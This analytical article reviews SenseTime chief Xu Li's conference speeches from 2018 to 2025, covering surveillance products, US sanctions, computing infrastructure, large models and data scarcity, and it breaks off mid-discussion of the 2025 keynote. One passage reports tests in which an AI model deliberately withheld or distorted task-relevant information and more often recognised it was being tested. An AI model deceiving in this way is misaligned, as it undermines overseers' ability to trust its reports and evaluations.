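# Xu Li's speeches at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 2018 to 2026

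## Xu Li, SenseTime and the first speeches, 2018 to 2020

Xu Li is a co-founder, chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company. He speaks regularly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a state-backed event that Shanghai has hosted since 2018. His speeches set out where he thinks AI is heading, and SenseTime tends to launch products in the same few days. In 2018 the company mainly sold software that recognises faces and objects. By 2026 Xu was speaking about safety and wide access to general-purpose models.

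SenseTime grew out of the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), which Tang Xiao'ou, a professor there, set up in 2001. By CUHK's account, he and his team founded the company in 2014. In 2018 Tang was SenseTime's founder and chairman, and Xu was its co-founder and chief executive. By 2022 Xu was also chairman. Tang also spoke at the early conferences, and headlines from those years about "SenseTime's founder" refer to him.

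### The business and its vocabulary

SenseTime began in computer vision, software that recognises what is in images and video, including faces, objects and movements. MIT CSAIL's *SenseTime Tech Talk*, the notice of a company lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes recognising objects and movements as much harder than recognising faces. In 2018 such software learned mostly from labelled data, meaning examples that people had marked with the right answer, such as photographs tagged with the name of the person in them. Labelling takes a lot of work, and KrASIA's *SenseTime CEO extols power of AI to augment scientific discovery* reported that by 2021 Xu was predicting that algorithms would no longer need it.

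His later speeches concern different kinds of AI systems. A foundation model, or large model, is trained on a broad range of data and can be used for many tasks. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help.

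SenseTime was not yet doing any of this in 2018. In an interview with KrASIA that spring, *How to make money from the digitization of the physical world*, Xu named four markets: smart cities, mobile apps, smartphones and vehicles. He said that each brought in about 100 million yuan and that the company had made a profit the year before. Vehicles would take longest, he said, because a self-driving car needs more than a set of algorithms. Lee (2018) reported for the technology site TechNode that by September SenseTime had a valuation above $4.5 billion and more than 700 customers, including Honda, Huawei, Xiaomi and the bank card network UnionPay.

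Xu used "smart city" to mean a city that officials manage with large amounts of data, including surveillance footage, phone signals and records of transport, health and spending. He expected security cameras in buildings and airports to be connected to one another. SenseTime would supply a shared way of describing people, vehicles and things. For people, he mentioned hair colour, hometown and clothes.

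Xu did see a problem with privacy, though he described it in commercial terms. He told an interviewer from 36Kr, KrASIA's parent company, that personal data was hard to sell because people get scared. Someone who gets an advertisement for doors just after their own door breaks, for example, may suspect that someone is watching their house. Xu answered that a commercial profile contains a person's attributes but not their identity. A system might judge that a person looks like someone from north-east China and show them an advertisement for dumplings without knowing who they are.

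### The conference and its two kinds of forum

The first WAIC ran from 17 to 19 September 2018. The Shanghai municipal government organised it with six national bodies: the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, and the national academies of science and of engineering (CUHK, 2018). Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter in which he wrote that AI gives the economy new energy and also raises new issues, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The programme had one main forum, 33 themed forums and 335 speakers, according to Shine's *West Bund in Xuhui District to be powered by AI-featured urban management*. SenseTime was a strategic partner of the conference.

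The main forum consists of the official plenary sessions, including the opening. City leaders speak there first, followed by the heads of large technology companies. A company forum is a session that SenseTime organises within the conference, where it launches most of its products. The company forum is not wholly private. SenseTime (2025) said it organised that year's forum under the guidance of the WAIC organising committee and hosted it jointly with an AI committee of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce. Xu was then the rotating chair of that AI committee's presidium.

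Reports use "keynote" for speeches at both the main conference and SenseTime's own forum, so the two are easy to confuse. Xu appeared at both in some years. In 2021 he joined an opening ceremony session with Masayoshi Son of SoftBank on 8 July, and the company forum followed a day later (SenseTime, 2021). In 2025 he gave a main-forum keynote and also spoke at a company forum that China Daily's *Chinese AI company SenseTime unveils embodied intelligence platform Wuneng* (2025) placed "on the sidelines" of the conference. There is no sign of him among the main-forum speakers from 2018 to 2020.

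The record of what he said is uneven. SenseTime published a full transcript of the 2025 main-forum keynote, Xu (2025), in *A Decade of AI Evolution*. For 2020 to 2022, the main sources are the company's own summaries, which quote a few sentences and otherwise cover products and guests. Press reports cover the 2026 keynote. For 2018 and 2019, there are short news reports and one printed programme, but no known transcript of either speech. SenseTime's website links to a highlights video for every company forum since 2018. Xu may have raised subjects that the summaries and news reports omit.

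### 2018: AI as the new steam engine

Lee's article is the best account of Xu's speech at the first conference. Xu argued that traditional economies were losing momentum and that AI would drive the next stage of growth, much as the steam engine had driven the industrial revolution. He offered three signs that this had begun. Production of CMOS sensors, the chips that capture images in phone cameras, had surged since 2014. Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, had grown very fast since 2017. Short video had boomed since late 2017. Xu attributed all this growth to the wider use of AI.

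The figures show that the cameras and fast processors needed for computer vision were becoming plentiful, but they do not show that AI was already moving the economy. Lee attributed the surge in sensors to smartphones and internet-connected devices, which people were buying for many reasons besides AI. Video games and cryptocurrency mining also contributed to Nvidia's growth in those years. Xu himself said AI could become a powerful engine only after "large-scale application and integration with different industries".

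The rest of the speech was about data. Xu said that Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, is closer to a platform for sharing data than to the car-sharing service most people consider it, since every passenger provides a destination and a route. That information is structured because users type it into the same fields in the same format. Visual recognition, which SenseTime sold, could turn unstructured information, such as a street scene or a shop floor, into something a machine can process, and Xu expected AI to turn "everything into data" in this way.

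The company's launches that week put the idea into practice. 张 and 郜 (2018) reported in a Shanghai evening newspaper article, *搭建有温度的公共空间管理平台*, that it presented a management system for public space at a themed forum on 18 September. The first site was the West Bund, the stretch of riverside where the conference took place. The system combined face recognition, crowd monitoring, image search and tracking of people's movements. It alerted the nearest guards if a bicycle strayed onto the running track or someone lingered in an unusual way. It could also help find lost children and elderly people. In the spring Xu had reassured customers that a commercial profile need not contain an identity. That reassurance does not apply to this system, because one of its purposes is to find particular people.

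SenseTime also announced during the conference that it would invest 800 million yuan, about $118 million, in an AI supercomputing centre in Shanghai, which it planned to start in 2020. Shine reported the plan along with agreements to develop AI for the city's metro, harbour and food-quality checks.

Lee did not name the session at which Xu spoke. Xu may have spoken at the forum of 18 September, but 张 and 郜 mentioned neither him nor the organiser. He probably did not speak at the main forum, where Tang represented SenseTime with a talk titled "AI Love without Boundaries", a pun on the Chinese word for love. Yicai Global's *AI Needs Integrating With Traditional Industries, SenseTime Founder Says* (2018) summarised Tang's argument that AI should strengthen traditional industries and not overturn them. Xu's remark about integration is similar, so the two speeches could be confused.

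Speakers at the main forum were already discussing risk that year. Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a Chinese-language collection of the speeches, includes one by Pony Ma, the head of Tencent. He asked whether people would be able to understand AI, control it, share in its use and rely on it, and whether a particular person must always answer for its decisions. Robin Li of Baidu told the same audience that AI's highest principle is to be safe and controllable. Lee's article contains nothing similar from Xu, but it is a short news report and the other two speeches survive at length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

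### 2019: a headquarters in Shanghai

The 2019 conference followed the same pattern as 2018. Tang gave one of the opening keynotes on 29 August, on what original innovation requires, according to SenseTime's *WAIC 2019 Kicks Off in Shanghai* (2019). Xu spoke two days later at the company forum, whose theme was "AInergy".

The place and title of this speech are certain. SenseTime's programme lists Xu's talk, "The Inheritance and Innovation of AI Development", at 9:10 for 15 minutes, directly after the opening address by Wu Jincheng, the head of Shanghai's economy and informatization commission. Academics from MIT and the University of Chicago followed, then three SenseTime managers with ten minutes each on health, education and cars.

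Little record remains of what Xu argued under that title, because the press focused on SenseTime setting up its Chinese headquarters in Shanghai. According to *SenseTime announces new headquarters in Shanghai during WAIC* (Zhu), Xu told the forum that the company would develop applications in the city for transport, shops and payments, and fit its work to China's tradition and culture. *SenseTime establish Chinese HQ in Shanghai* (He, 2019) adds that the mayor unveiled the nameplates and that the company signed an agreement with the municipality. It also describes one application already under way, a system on shuttle buses that identifies the driver by face and warns of signs of tiredness or distraction.

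These reports provide little evidence of Xu's ideas, but they show that SenseTime had close ties to the city. Shanghai was a host of the conference and a partner in SenseTime's projects, and a municipal official opened the company's own forum.

### The US restrictions

On 7 October 2019, five weeks after that year's forum, the US Department of Commerce announced that it was adding SenseTime and 27 other Chinese companies and government bodies to its Entity List. The rule took effect two days later. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules. The department's notice linked the listed organisations to human rights abuses in Xinjiang, in western China, specifically the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

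The US Treasury took a second measure on 10 December 2021, adding SenseTime Group to its list of Chinese military-industrial complex companies. Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on that list. The Treasury said it did this because SenseTime owned or controlled a Shenzhen company whose face recognition programs could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying Uyghurs. SenseTime, which was then preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, called the accusations unfounded.

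Xu's speeches of 2018 and 2019 came before both measures. His July 2020 speech was the first in which he could have responded to them, and SenseTime's summary of it contains no reference to the Entity List. Tang had touched on relations between the two countries in 2018, when he told the main forum that the Pacific was wide enough for the AI of both China and the United States.

### 2020: the long tail and OpenMMLab

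The third conference opened on 9 July 2020, with much of it moved online because of the pandemic. SenseTime held its forum the next day, on site and by video, under the theme "AI+: Innovate for a Better Tomorrow". The company's software also produced some of the visuals for the wider event, where speakers who could not travel appeared on stage as holograms. They included Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the American investment firm Blackstone, and Cristiano Amon of the chipmaker Qualcomm. The Entity List, which restricts what a listed company may buy, had evidently not kept American executives away from the conference.

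Xu spoke about the "long tail" of problems that AI could solve. When problems are sorted by how often they occur, the head is a few common tasks with many paying customers, such as unlocking a phone with a face, and the tail is a very large number of rare tasks, such as spotting a particular fault in a particular machine. In the remarks that SenseTime (2020) published, Xu said technology "should not be limited to serving the head only" and called for work on the under-represented problems in the tail. In his view, AI had already proved useful across industries, and it was now up to people to notice the problems in their daily lives and find solutions.

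A rare problem has few examples to learn from and few buyers to share the cost of labelling them, so a company that builds a separate system for each task will tend to stick to common problems. The published remarks do not discuss how SenseTime would pay for work on rare ones.

The upgrade to OpenMMLab that Xu announced alongside the speech does bear on the difficulty. OpenMMLab is a collection of free, open-source software for computer vision. The Multimedia Laboratory, by then run jointly by SenseTime and CUHK, started it in 2018 to encourage exchange among researchers and make results reproducible, so that one team can run another's method and check that it works. SenseTime expected the new version to give the public more than 100 algorithms and 600 pre-trained models, across more than ten areas of research.

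A pre-trained model has already been trained on a large set of examples, so a user can adapt it to a related task with far fewer examples than training from scratch would need. Problems in the tail require this kind of help. But the user still needs the skill to adapt the model, and in 2020 OpenMMLab's users were mainly AI researchers. The numbers were also a forecast that the company made at launch.

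Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, said that developers must act responsibly so that later generations benefit from decisions made now. Kiren Kumar, a Singaporean official, stressed ethical use and public trust. In the sentences that SenseTime chose to quote, Xu Li, its chief executive, talked about problems to which AI had not yet been applied and did not discuss harm that it might do.

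## General AI, computing infrastructure and large models, 2021 to 2024

On 8 July 2021 Xu gave a keynote at the conference's opening ceremony, his first known speech at the main forum. A year earlier he had called for work on the rare problems that AI had neglected. He now proposed a technical approach to them and argued that it would also speed up science.

### 2021: machine conjecture

Xu started from the shortage of labelled data for rare events. According to KrASIA, his example was fire emergencies, which may provide too few training samples for AI to work well. He expected "general AI", meaning AI that mimics human cognition, to get round this by using large amounts of computing power instead of a fixed stock of labelled data. He also called it "interactive cognition".

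KrASIA did not report how computing power would replace labels, but researchers already had two main methods in 2021. A model can learn by predicting missing parts of a text or an image, so the right answers come from the data itself. A system can also practise in a simulation and learn from the results. Both methods take a lot of computation, and neither removes the need for data. The first needs a huge amount of raw material. The second needs a realistic simulation, because a system trained on simulated fires that spread incorrectly will learn the wrong lessons.

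Xu then turned to science. The British mathematician Alan Turing had asked in 1950 whether machines can think. Xu asked what he considered a simpler question, whether machines can formulate suppositions, and answered yes. He called this machine conjecture. He argued that people understand little of the unknown world and that machine predictions could lead them to scientific truths sooner. He expected the first gains in medical research, the life sciences and materials science, and later breakthroughs comparable to Newton's laws of motion or Einstein's ideas.

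A prediction that nobody can explain can count as a discovery, depending on what someone does with it. For example, software can predict the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and researchers can check the shape by experiment. If the experiment confirms the prediction, they have learned something new about that protein, even if they do not know how the software reached it. Science has long accepted such discoveries. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them.

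Newton's laws go further, because a few short statements cover both falling objects and orbiting moons, and people can apply them to cases nobody has observed. An unexplained prediction gives much less guidance about where it will fail. Machine conjecture therefore supports Xu's claim about speed better than it supports the comparison with Newton. "Conjecture" is itself a modest term, since mathematicians use it for a statement that still needs a proof.

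Like Xu, Hu Houkun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, stressed computing power at the same opening, calling for it to become a public resource like water and electricity (Ye and Gao, 2021). He also wanted very large pre-trained models, so that developers would need only a little data from their own industry.

Xu held a dialogue at the ceremony with Neil Shen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to SenseTime, they discussed AI in Shanghai and how to promote fairness in its use. The company's summary does not quote either man on the subject, but the session's title, "Path to Inclusion", suggests that they had wide access in mind more than bias in algorithms.

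### The Trisolaran comparison

KrASIA also reported, in the caption to an archive photograph of Xu, that he had likened AI to the Trisolarans, the aliens in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels, who share all their thoughts openly and cannot deceive. It did not report what point he was making, or whether he made the comparison in the keynote.

He may have meant that open communication helps science, which would fit a speech about discovery, but this is only a guess. Wu Zhongliang (2024), of China's Institute of Earthquake Forecasting, later argued in a journal article that the Trisolarans' transparency and their advanced technology are logically connected.

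If Xu meant that AI systems cannot deceive, later tests contradict him. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that in about 13 per cent of trials across a set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. Extra training cut the rate to 0.4 per cent, but the model also recognised more often that it was in a test, which may explain part of the fall.

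SenseTime had a commercial reason to bring up the novels. At its own forum the next day, it announced a partnership with the copyright owner, The Three-Body Universe, to create an "immersive" entertainment experience. Liu said by video link that he was joining SenseTime as director of a science fiction research centre, as Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi writer Liu Cixin joins AI tech firm SenseTime* (2021) reported.

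### The 2021 company forum and ethics

The theme of the company forum on 9 July was "AI+: Ecosystem". Xu had 35 minutes on the programme to present products and another 25 for a dialogue with Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing (SenseTime, 2021). The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt spoke about AI in biology.

Xu's first known remarks on governance date from these two days. In the keynote he said AI must develop in line with ethical governance. In the dialogue Xue called for more international cooperation on regulation. Xu described SenseTime's approach to ethics as "development-oriented", by which he meant balancing the aims of making AI sustainable, human-centric and controllable. He added that AI should be inclusive and advance human society.

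These are general aims. SenseTime's summary of the dialogue does not give an example of a use the company would refuse, or explain which aim should prevail when they conflict. For instance, a face recognition system can be fully under its operator's control and still harm the people it monitors.

### SenseCore and the Lin-gang computing centre

The main product of 2021 was SenseCore, which Xu introduced in the opening keynote. SenseTime describes it as AI infrastructure with three layers: computing power, software platforms and algorithms. The computing power comes from a data centre in Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai. Developers use SenseCore to process data and to train and run models. SenseTime compared SenseCore at its exhibition stand to a particle collider that breaks up and collides masses of data to find what is valuable.

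Xu presented SenseCore as a way to make AI cheaper, especially for the long tail of rare tasks. He also said that a "universal model" would define the coming era and that demand for computing power would grow exponentially. Applications can still become cheaper if enough of them share the large cost of infrastructure and a general model. Suppose this shared cost is F, N applications share it, and adapting the model to one application costs a. Each application then costs F/N + a. If a separate system for each application would cost c, and c is greater than a, sharing is cheaper once N exceeds F/(c − a).

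The saving therefore depends on the number of paid uses. If F keeps growing, as Xu's forecast implies, the supplier needs more customers or much cheaper adaptation to keep the price down. SenseTime's announcement does not give the costs needed to judge how close the company was to achieving this.

By April 2023 SenseCore had 27,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, and a total capacity of 5,000 petaflops, according to SenseTime (2023). One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, so the capacity per chip was about 185 trillion calculations a second. GPUs of the time reached that rate only with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. The total is therefore not comparable with rankings of scientific supercomputers, which use more precise arithmetic.

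The number of GPUs had grown to about 30,000 by the company's interim results that summer. A broker's report, Huatai Research's *AI 2.0 领军，“1+X”聚焦生成式 AI* (2025), put the computing power under SenseTime's management at 20,000 petaflops by August 2024. SenseTime had begun to operate computing equipment for others that year, so the fourfold rise in 16 months may not all have been in its own capacity. Huatai gave the peak capacity of SenseTime's own Lin-gang centre as 9,400 petaflops.

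### 2022: astronomy and a building manual

The 2022 conference, themed "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse", focused on the metaverse, then a popular term for shared virtual worlds. At the opening ceremony on 1 September, Xu joined a discussion about AI and the universe with Xue Lan; Li Di, the chief scientist of China's FAST radio telescope; and Zhou Jianping, the chief designer of the country's crewed space programme.

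SenseTime (2022) paraphrased Xu as saying that AI can help people answer questions about the universe that are complex, hard to imagine or outside the current consensus. He said it does this by finding rules in very large amounts of data, which people can then use as a guide. He listed mathematics, fluid mechanics, nuclear fusion, simulation of the Big Bang, protein structure and the basic molecules of life as areas where AI had already proved this. He also called for global collaboration on innovation.

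This repeats the idea of machine conjecture with more examples, some of which fit better than others. A model can predict a protein structure that nobody knew, and an experiment can later confirm it. A simulation of the Big Bang usually starts from accepted physical laws, so it may show what those laws imply without adding a new one.

In the same announcement, Shang Hailong, who ran SenseTime's Hong Kong business, talked about connecting the physical and digital worlds. Jian Yumin, who led the company's work on carbon neutrality, called AI the key technical support for cutting emissions. SenseTime expected efficient equipment at Lin-gang to save about 45 million kilowatt-hours a year. None of this came from Xu, and his reported remarks do not mention the metaverse.

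Xu's speech at the company forum the next day was more practical. It was titled "AI's Yingzao Fashi: Innovative Industrial Manual", after a Chinese building manual from the Song dynasty. Xu argued that AI needed standard parts, as builders had, before it could become an industry. Models would be those parts, which customers could combine for driver assistance, city management, surgical planning or computer games. SenseTime (2022) said it had produced more than 49,000 commercial models.

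Xu wrongly named Foguang Temple among the famous buildings that followed the manual. Its great hall dates from 857, under the Tang dynasty, and the manual appeared in 1103. SenseTime's own exhibition that week presented the temple as Tang architecture. The mistake does little harm to his argument, because he also said that norms form gradually as people gain experience, and a manual that wrote down what builders already did is a good example of this.

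The figure of 49,000 models is harder to reconcile with Xu's 2021 prediction of a universal model and an end to the dependence on labelled data. In 2022 SenseTime was still counting separate models by the thousand, and data labelling remained part of its standard production process. The company had automated much of the labelling and claimed a 600-fold increase in speed, which had probably lowered the cost.

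SenseTime launched four platforms at the forum, for cloud computing, connected roads and vehicles, game development and hospitals. Leaders of two Chinese chip companies, Biren and Enflame, joined a roundtable on computing, a pressing subject for SenseTime because it was on the US Entity List.

Robin Li of Baidu argued at that year's conference that AI had shifted from systems that tell things apart to systems that generate new content. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. SenseTime's summaries of Xu's two appearances contain no similar claim, although his universal model of 2021 had pointed towards general-purpose systems.

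### 2023: SenseNova

By the following summer the field's keyword had changed from "metaverse" to "large model", as the Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, put it. SenseTime had introduced SenseNova, its family of foundation models, on 10 April 2023. Xu explained the Chinese name, Ririxin ("new every day"), as a promise of rapid improvement. He again argued that demand for computing power was bound to surge, because models were growing exponentially and adding images and other media would greatly increase the amount of data.

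Xu is not known to have given a main-forum speech at the 2023 conference. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, spoke at the opening on 6 July, according to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), which does not mention Xu.

The next day, at the company forum, Xu and the chief scientist, Wang Xiaogang, presented upgrades to SenseNova. SenseChat 2.0 was a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It came in several sizes, some small enough to run on a phone. SenseMirage 3.0, which generates images, had grown from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters since April. Other models produced digital humans and three-dimensional copies of places and objects.

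Xu said that large models had caused "explosive growth in industry demand". He planned to build a strong general model and add specialist knowledge from each industry, making it cheaper and easier to use. This is the same cost argument as for SenseCore, except that customers share foundation models.

SenseTime (2023) listed uses in banking, hospitals, power grids and cars. In finance, it said a system connected to a customer's documents could give answers "100% based" on the customer's product descriptions. The company published no test results with this claim, which is a strong one because language models can misread a document or add things that are not in it.

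The published account of Xu's presentation contains no remarks on safety or regulation. SenseTime assigned a ten-minute talk on foundation models and ethics, on the same programme, to Zhang Wang, its general counsel and the chair of its ethics committee. A panel followed the talk. The committee's annual report for 2023 described managing the risks of generative AI as "an urgent agenda".

Some speakers at the main forum did discuss the dangers. Elon Musk said at the opening ceremony that the widening gap in computing power between machines and people would have profound effects, and that this was the most critical period for civilisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that open source was the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful.

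### 2024: the "super moment"

By 2024 SenseTime had large models to sell, and Xu asked in his main-forum speech whether they had changed anything yet. Gao and Ye (2024) reported in the Xinmin Evening News that Xu had long thought AI was "hot", with ChatGPT and OpenAI's video model Sora both causing a stir, but had not reached its "super moment". He said no application had gone deep enough into an industry to cause widespread change.

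He then said he had partly changed his mind. One of his old schoolteachers kept asking in a group chat how to use AI to write texts and make greeting pictures for a group of retired friends. Xu concluded that the super moment and its applications create each other. A breakthrough changes how people think, which leads them to use the technology, so widespread use is a sign that the breakthrough has come. By this reasoning, 2024 could already be the super moment. Liu (2024), in *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"*, reported only his more cautious statement that AI was still far from that point.

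The story about the teacher and the greeting pictures is weak evidence for the change of mind. It shows that generative AI had reached people with no technical background, but Xu's test was whether it had changed industries. In March he had told a developers' conference that the new AI tools could solve less than 10 per cent of problems and had not clearly raised productivity, according to AAStocks' *商湯科技徐立:業界已開始AI 2.0生產力工具 惟目前解決問題不足一成* (2024).

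Xu named three things that would help bring the moment about, one of which was deeper reasoning. He joked that large models were to some extent memorisers that had learned the facts by heart, and said that what little intelligence they had came from the chains of reasoning behind the text on the internet. He therefore wanted more synthetic data, or artificially generated examples, especially of advanced thinking. *China’s AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show* (Cao and Jiang, 2024) quoted him as saying that building such data in specialised industries was the key to China's success in AI.

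For example, a model learns little about how an assessor decided an insurance claim if the record contains only the final decision. A synthetic example can set out each step, from reading the policy to checking the damage. But someone has to check the steps, because the model will also learn any errors in them. Xu may have valued specialised industries because they have experts and real outcomes to check against.

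Xu also wanted models to respond in real time, by running partly on phones and other devices and partly in the cloud. His remaining condition was controllability, the closest he came to discussing safety in the known accounts of his 2024 speeches. He said that a tool people cannot control brings only limited gains in efficiency, and that a tool does not have to perform very well, but its users need to know where it performs badly.

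Knowing where a system fails is a safety requirement. A doctor who knows that a model is unreliable on rare diseases can ignore its advice about them. However, Xu's reason for wanting to know where a system fails was usefulness, and he did not discuss misuse or who should enforce the limits. SenseTime was also using "controllable" as a selling point that week. Its new product Vimi let users turn a single photograph of a person into a video and precisely control the face and upper body. The person in the photograph had no such control, and the launch announcement does not mention any check on consent.

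### SenseNova 5.5 and the company forum of 2024

SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.5 at its own forum on 5 July. *SenseTime Unveils Upgraded SenseNova 5.5 Large Model, China's Answer to GPT-4o* (Sun, 2024) gave its size as 600 billion parameters. The company claimed a 30 per cent improvement on the April version. The training data included a large amount of synthetic reasoning, in line with Xu's speech.

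A related model, SenseNova 5o, could respond to live sound and video. In the demonstration it recognised the conference from the words on an employee's badge strap, described a toy dog, summarised a page of a book and noticed when someone drew a bigger smile on a sketched rabbit. SenseTime called it China's first real-time multimodal model and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was the developer's own demonstration on chosen tasks, so it does not show how often the model fails.

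Xu claimed that SenseNova 5.5 beat GPT-4o on five of eight key measures, citing OpenCompass, a platform that compares models. Yicai's *SenseTime Sinks Despite Chinese AI Firm Launching Updated LLM* reported that SenseTime's shares fell 16.1 per cent that day.

The company presented lower prices and a growing customer list as signs of adoption. SenseTime (2024) said that more than 3,000 government and corporate customers had deployed SenseNova. An on-device version cost as little as 9.90 yuan per device per year. In farming, the company claimed that its model cut material use by 20 per cent and raised yields by 15 per cent, but it did not name the crops or describe a trial. The number of customers is also weak evidence of how much they use a model, so these figures do not settle Xu's question about the super moment.

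SenseTime also tried to win business customers from OpenAI, which planned to restrict access to its models from mainland China. Customers who switched would get 50 million free tokens and help with moving their software. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2024) reported the offer and suggested that OpenAI's move might help Chinese developers advance.

The 2024 conference added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its official name. The programme SenseTime (2024) published for its own forum had no session on ethics, unlike the previous year's. Xu called 2024 "a critical year for large models" because they were moving from one kind of data to several. No known account of his speeches that year includes a comment on regulation.

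## The 2025 keynote: where intelligence comes from

On 26 July 2025 Xu gave a main-forum keynote called "A Decade of AI Evolution". A year earlier he had joked that large models were partly memorisers of facts. This time he asked where AI would get its knowledge once it had used up what people had written, and answered that machines would have to learn by acting in the physical world. He also launched a SenseTime model that generates video in which machines can practise.

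### Three stages

Xu divided the recent history of AI by what the systems learned from. Perception AI, which he dated to 2011–2012, learned from human labels and needed a separate model for each task. SenseTime's SenseFoundry platform ended up with more than 10,000 models.

Generative AI, which Xu dated to 2017–2018, learned from unlabeled text on the internet. He said that the internet holds far more images and video than text, but that text has a much higher "knowledge density", which he believed was why language models can handle so many different tasks. In 2021 he had expected computing power to end the dependence on labels. Language models largely did without labels, but they still relied on human work, in the form of text that people had written.

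The third stage is embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle and can learn from the results. For example, a robot that pushes a cup and tips it over gets information about weight and balance that a photograph of the cup does not contain.

Xu described multimodal models as an intermediate step. SenseTime had trained a model on images and text together, including long chains of reasoning that used both, and he said it then improved at problems stated only in text. He took this as a sign that images contain knowledge that can improve a language model. But he gave no figures, and the long reasoning examples might have helped even without the images. SenseTime could test this by training a second model on the same examples with the images removed.

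### Checking the arithmetic

Xu compared the first two stages by the amount of human work in their data. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in a 2012 breakthrough by Geoffrey Hinton's team, had about 14 million images, which he said would take one person 10 years to label. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was trained on 750 billion tokens, which he said would take one person 100,000 years to write. Xu called this a thousandfold increase, but by his own figures it is ten thousandfold.

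His estimate for labelling is plausible, at about 3,800 images a day, or one every seven or eight seconds over an eight-hour day. His estimate for writing works out at about 20,500 tokens a day, or roughly 16,000 English words, which hardly anyone could keep up. At 2,000 words a day, the writing would take about eight times as long.

The amounts of data also need correcting. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, puts the full ImageNet collection at over 15 million images, but the contest they won used a subset with about 1.2 million training images. Their winning entry combined seven networks, two of which were first trained on the full collection. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The five networks trained only on the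 contest images had a combined error rate of 16.4 per cent. Most of the improvement over the runner-up therefore needed less than a tenth of the images that Xu cited.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original GPT-3 paper, reports that the model was trained on 300 billion tokens. The five training data sets contained 499 billion tokens in total, but the developers drew on them unevenly, going through Wikipedia more than three times and using less than half of the filtered web pages.

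| Data | Amount | One person's work at Xu's pace |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Xu's figure | 14 million images | 10 years |
| ImageNet contest, training images | 1.2 million images | about 10 months |
| GPT-3, Xu's figure | 750 billion tokens | 100,000 years |
| GPT-3, all data sets | 499 billion tokens | about 67,000 years |
| GPT-3, tokens used in training | 300 billion tokens | 40,000 years |

With the contest images and GPT-3's training tokens, the increase is about 47,000-fold. The corrections therefore strengthen Xu's point that text gave AI access to far more human work. However, years of work are a crude measure of knowledge, since much web text repeats other text.

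### When the text runs out

Xu said natural-language data was projected to run out by 2027 or 2028. He did not name a source, but the dates match a forecast from the research group Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times.

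The date depends on how fast training sets grow. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues found that sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend alone, a training set would reach the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens after t years, where 10 × 2.4^t = 300, which gives t ≈ 3.9, or 2028. The full forecast also accounts for growth in computing power and has an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

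The stock of text would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more data, as they often do because small models are cheaper to run. If they used five times the usual amount of data for a given amount of computing power, the stock would last until 2027. Xu's dates are therefore reasonable central estimates, but he left out the wide range around them. In 2022, Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but it moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections and that models could reuse the same data.

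Stanford HAI's more recent *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the range from 2026 to 2032. It adds that some leading researchers believe high-quality text has already run out.

Even if they are right, other sources of data remain besides robots. Villalobos and colleagues suggested using synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and using existing data more efficiently, and they expected such efforts to succeed. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human data in the first, broad phase of training, but reported that it helps in later phases, including with reasoning. Developers were also getting better results by cleaning and selecting the data they already had.

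Video is also plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images and video on the web amount to about 1,650 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion for text on indexed web pages. The comparison is rough because they count each image, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens.

In Shanghai that September, Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, made an argument similar to Xu's. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reported his view that AI was reaching the limits of human data and would next learn continually from experience. Sutton and David Silver had set out this idea in an essay in April. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by attempting mathematical proofs, which a computer then checked. This kind of learning doesn't require contact with the physical world.

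The shortage of text is therefore a good reason to look for new sources of data, but it does not show that the next source must be physical. Xu's case is stronger for robots, because a robot hand cannot learn from text alone exactly how hard it can grip a particular egg.

### The kitten experiment

Xu supported his third stage with an experiment on kittens that the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. In his account, a rod connected two cats, and one could move freely while the other could only watch. Both saw the same things, but the active one learned much faster.

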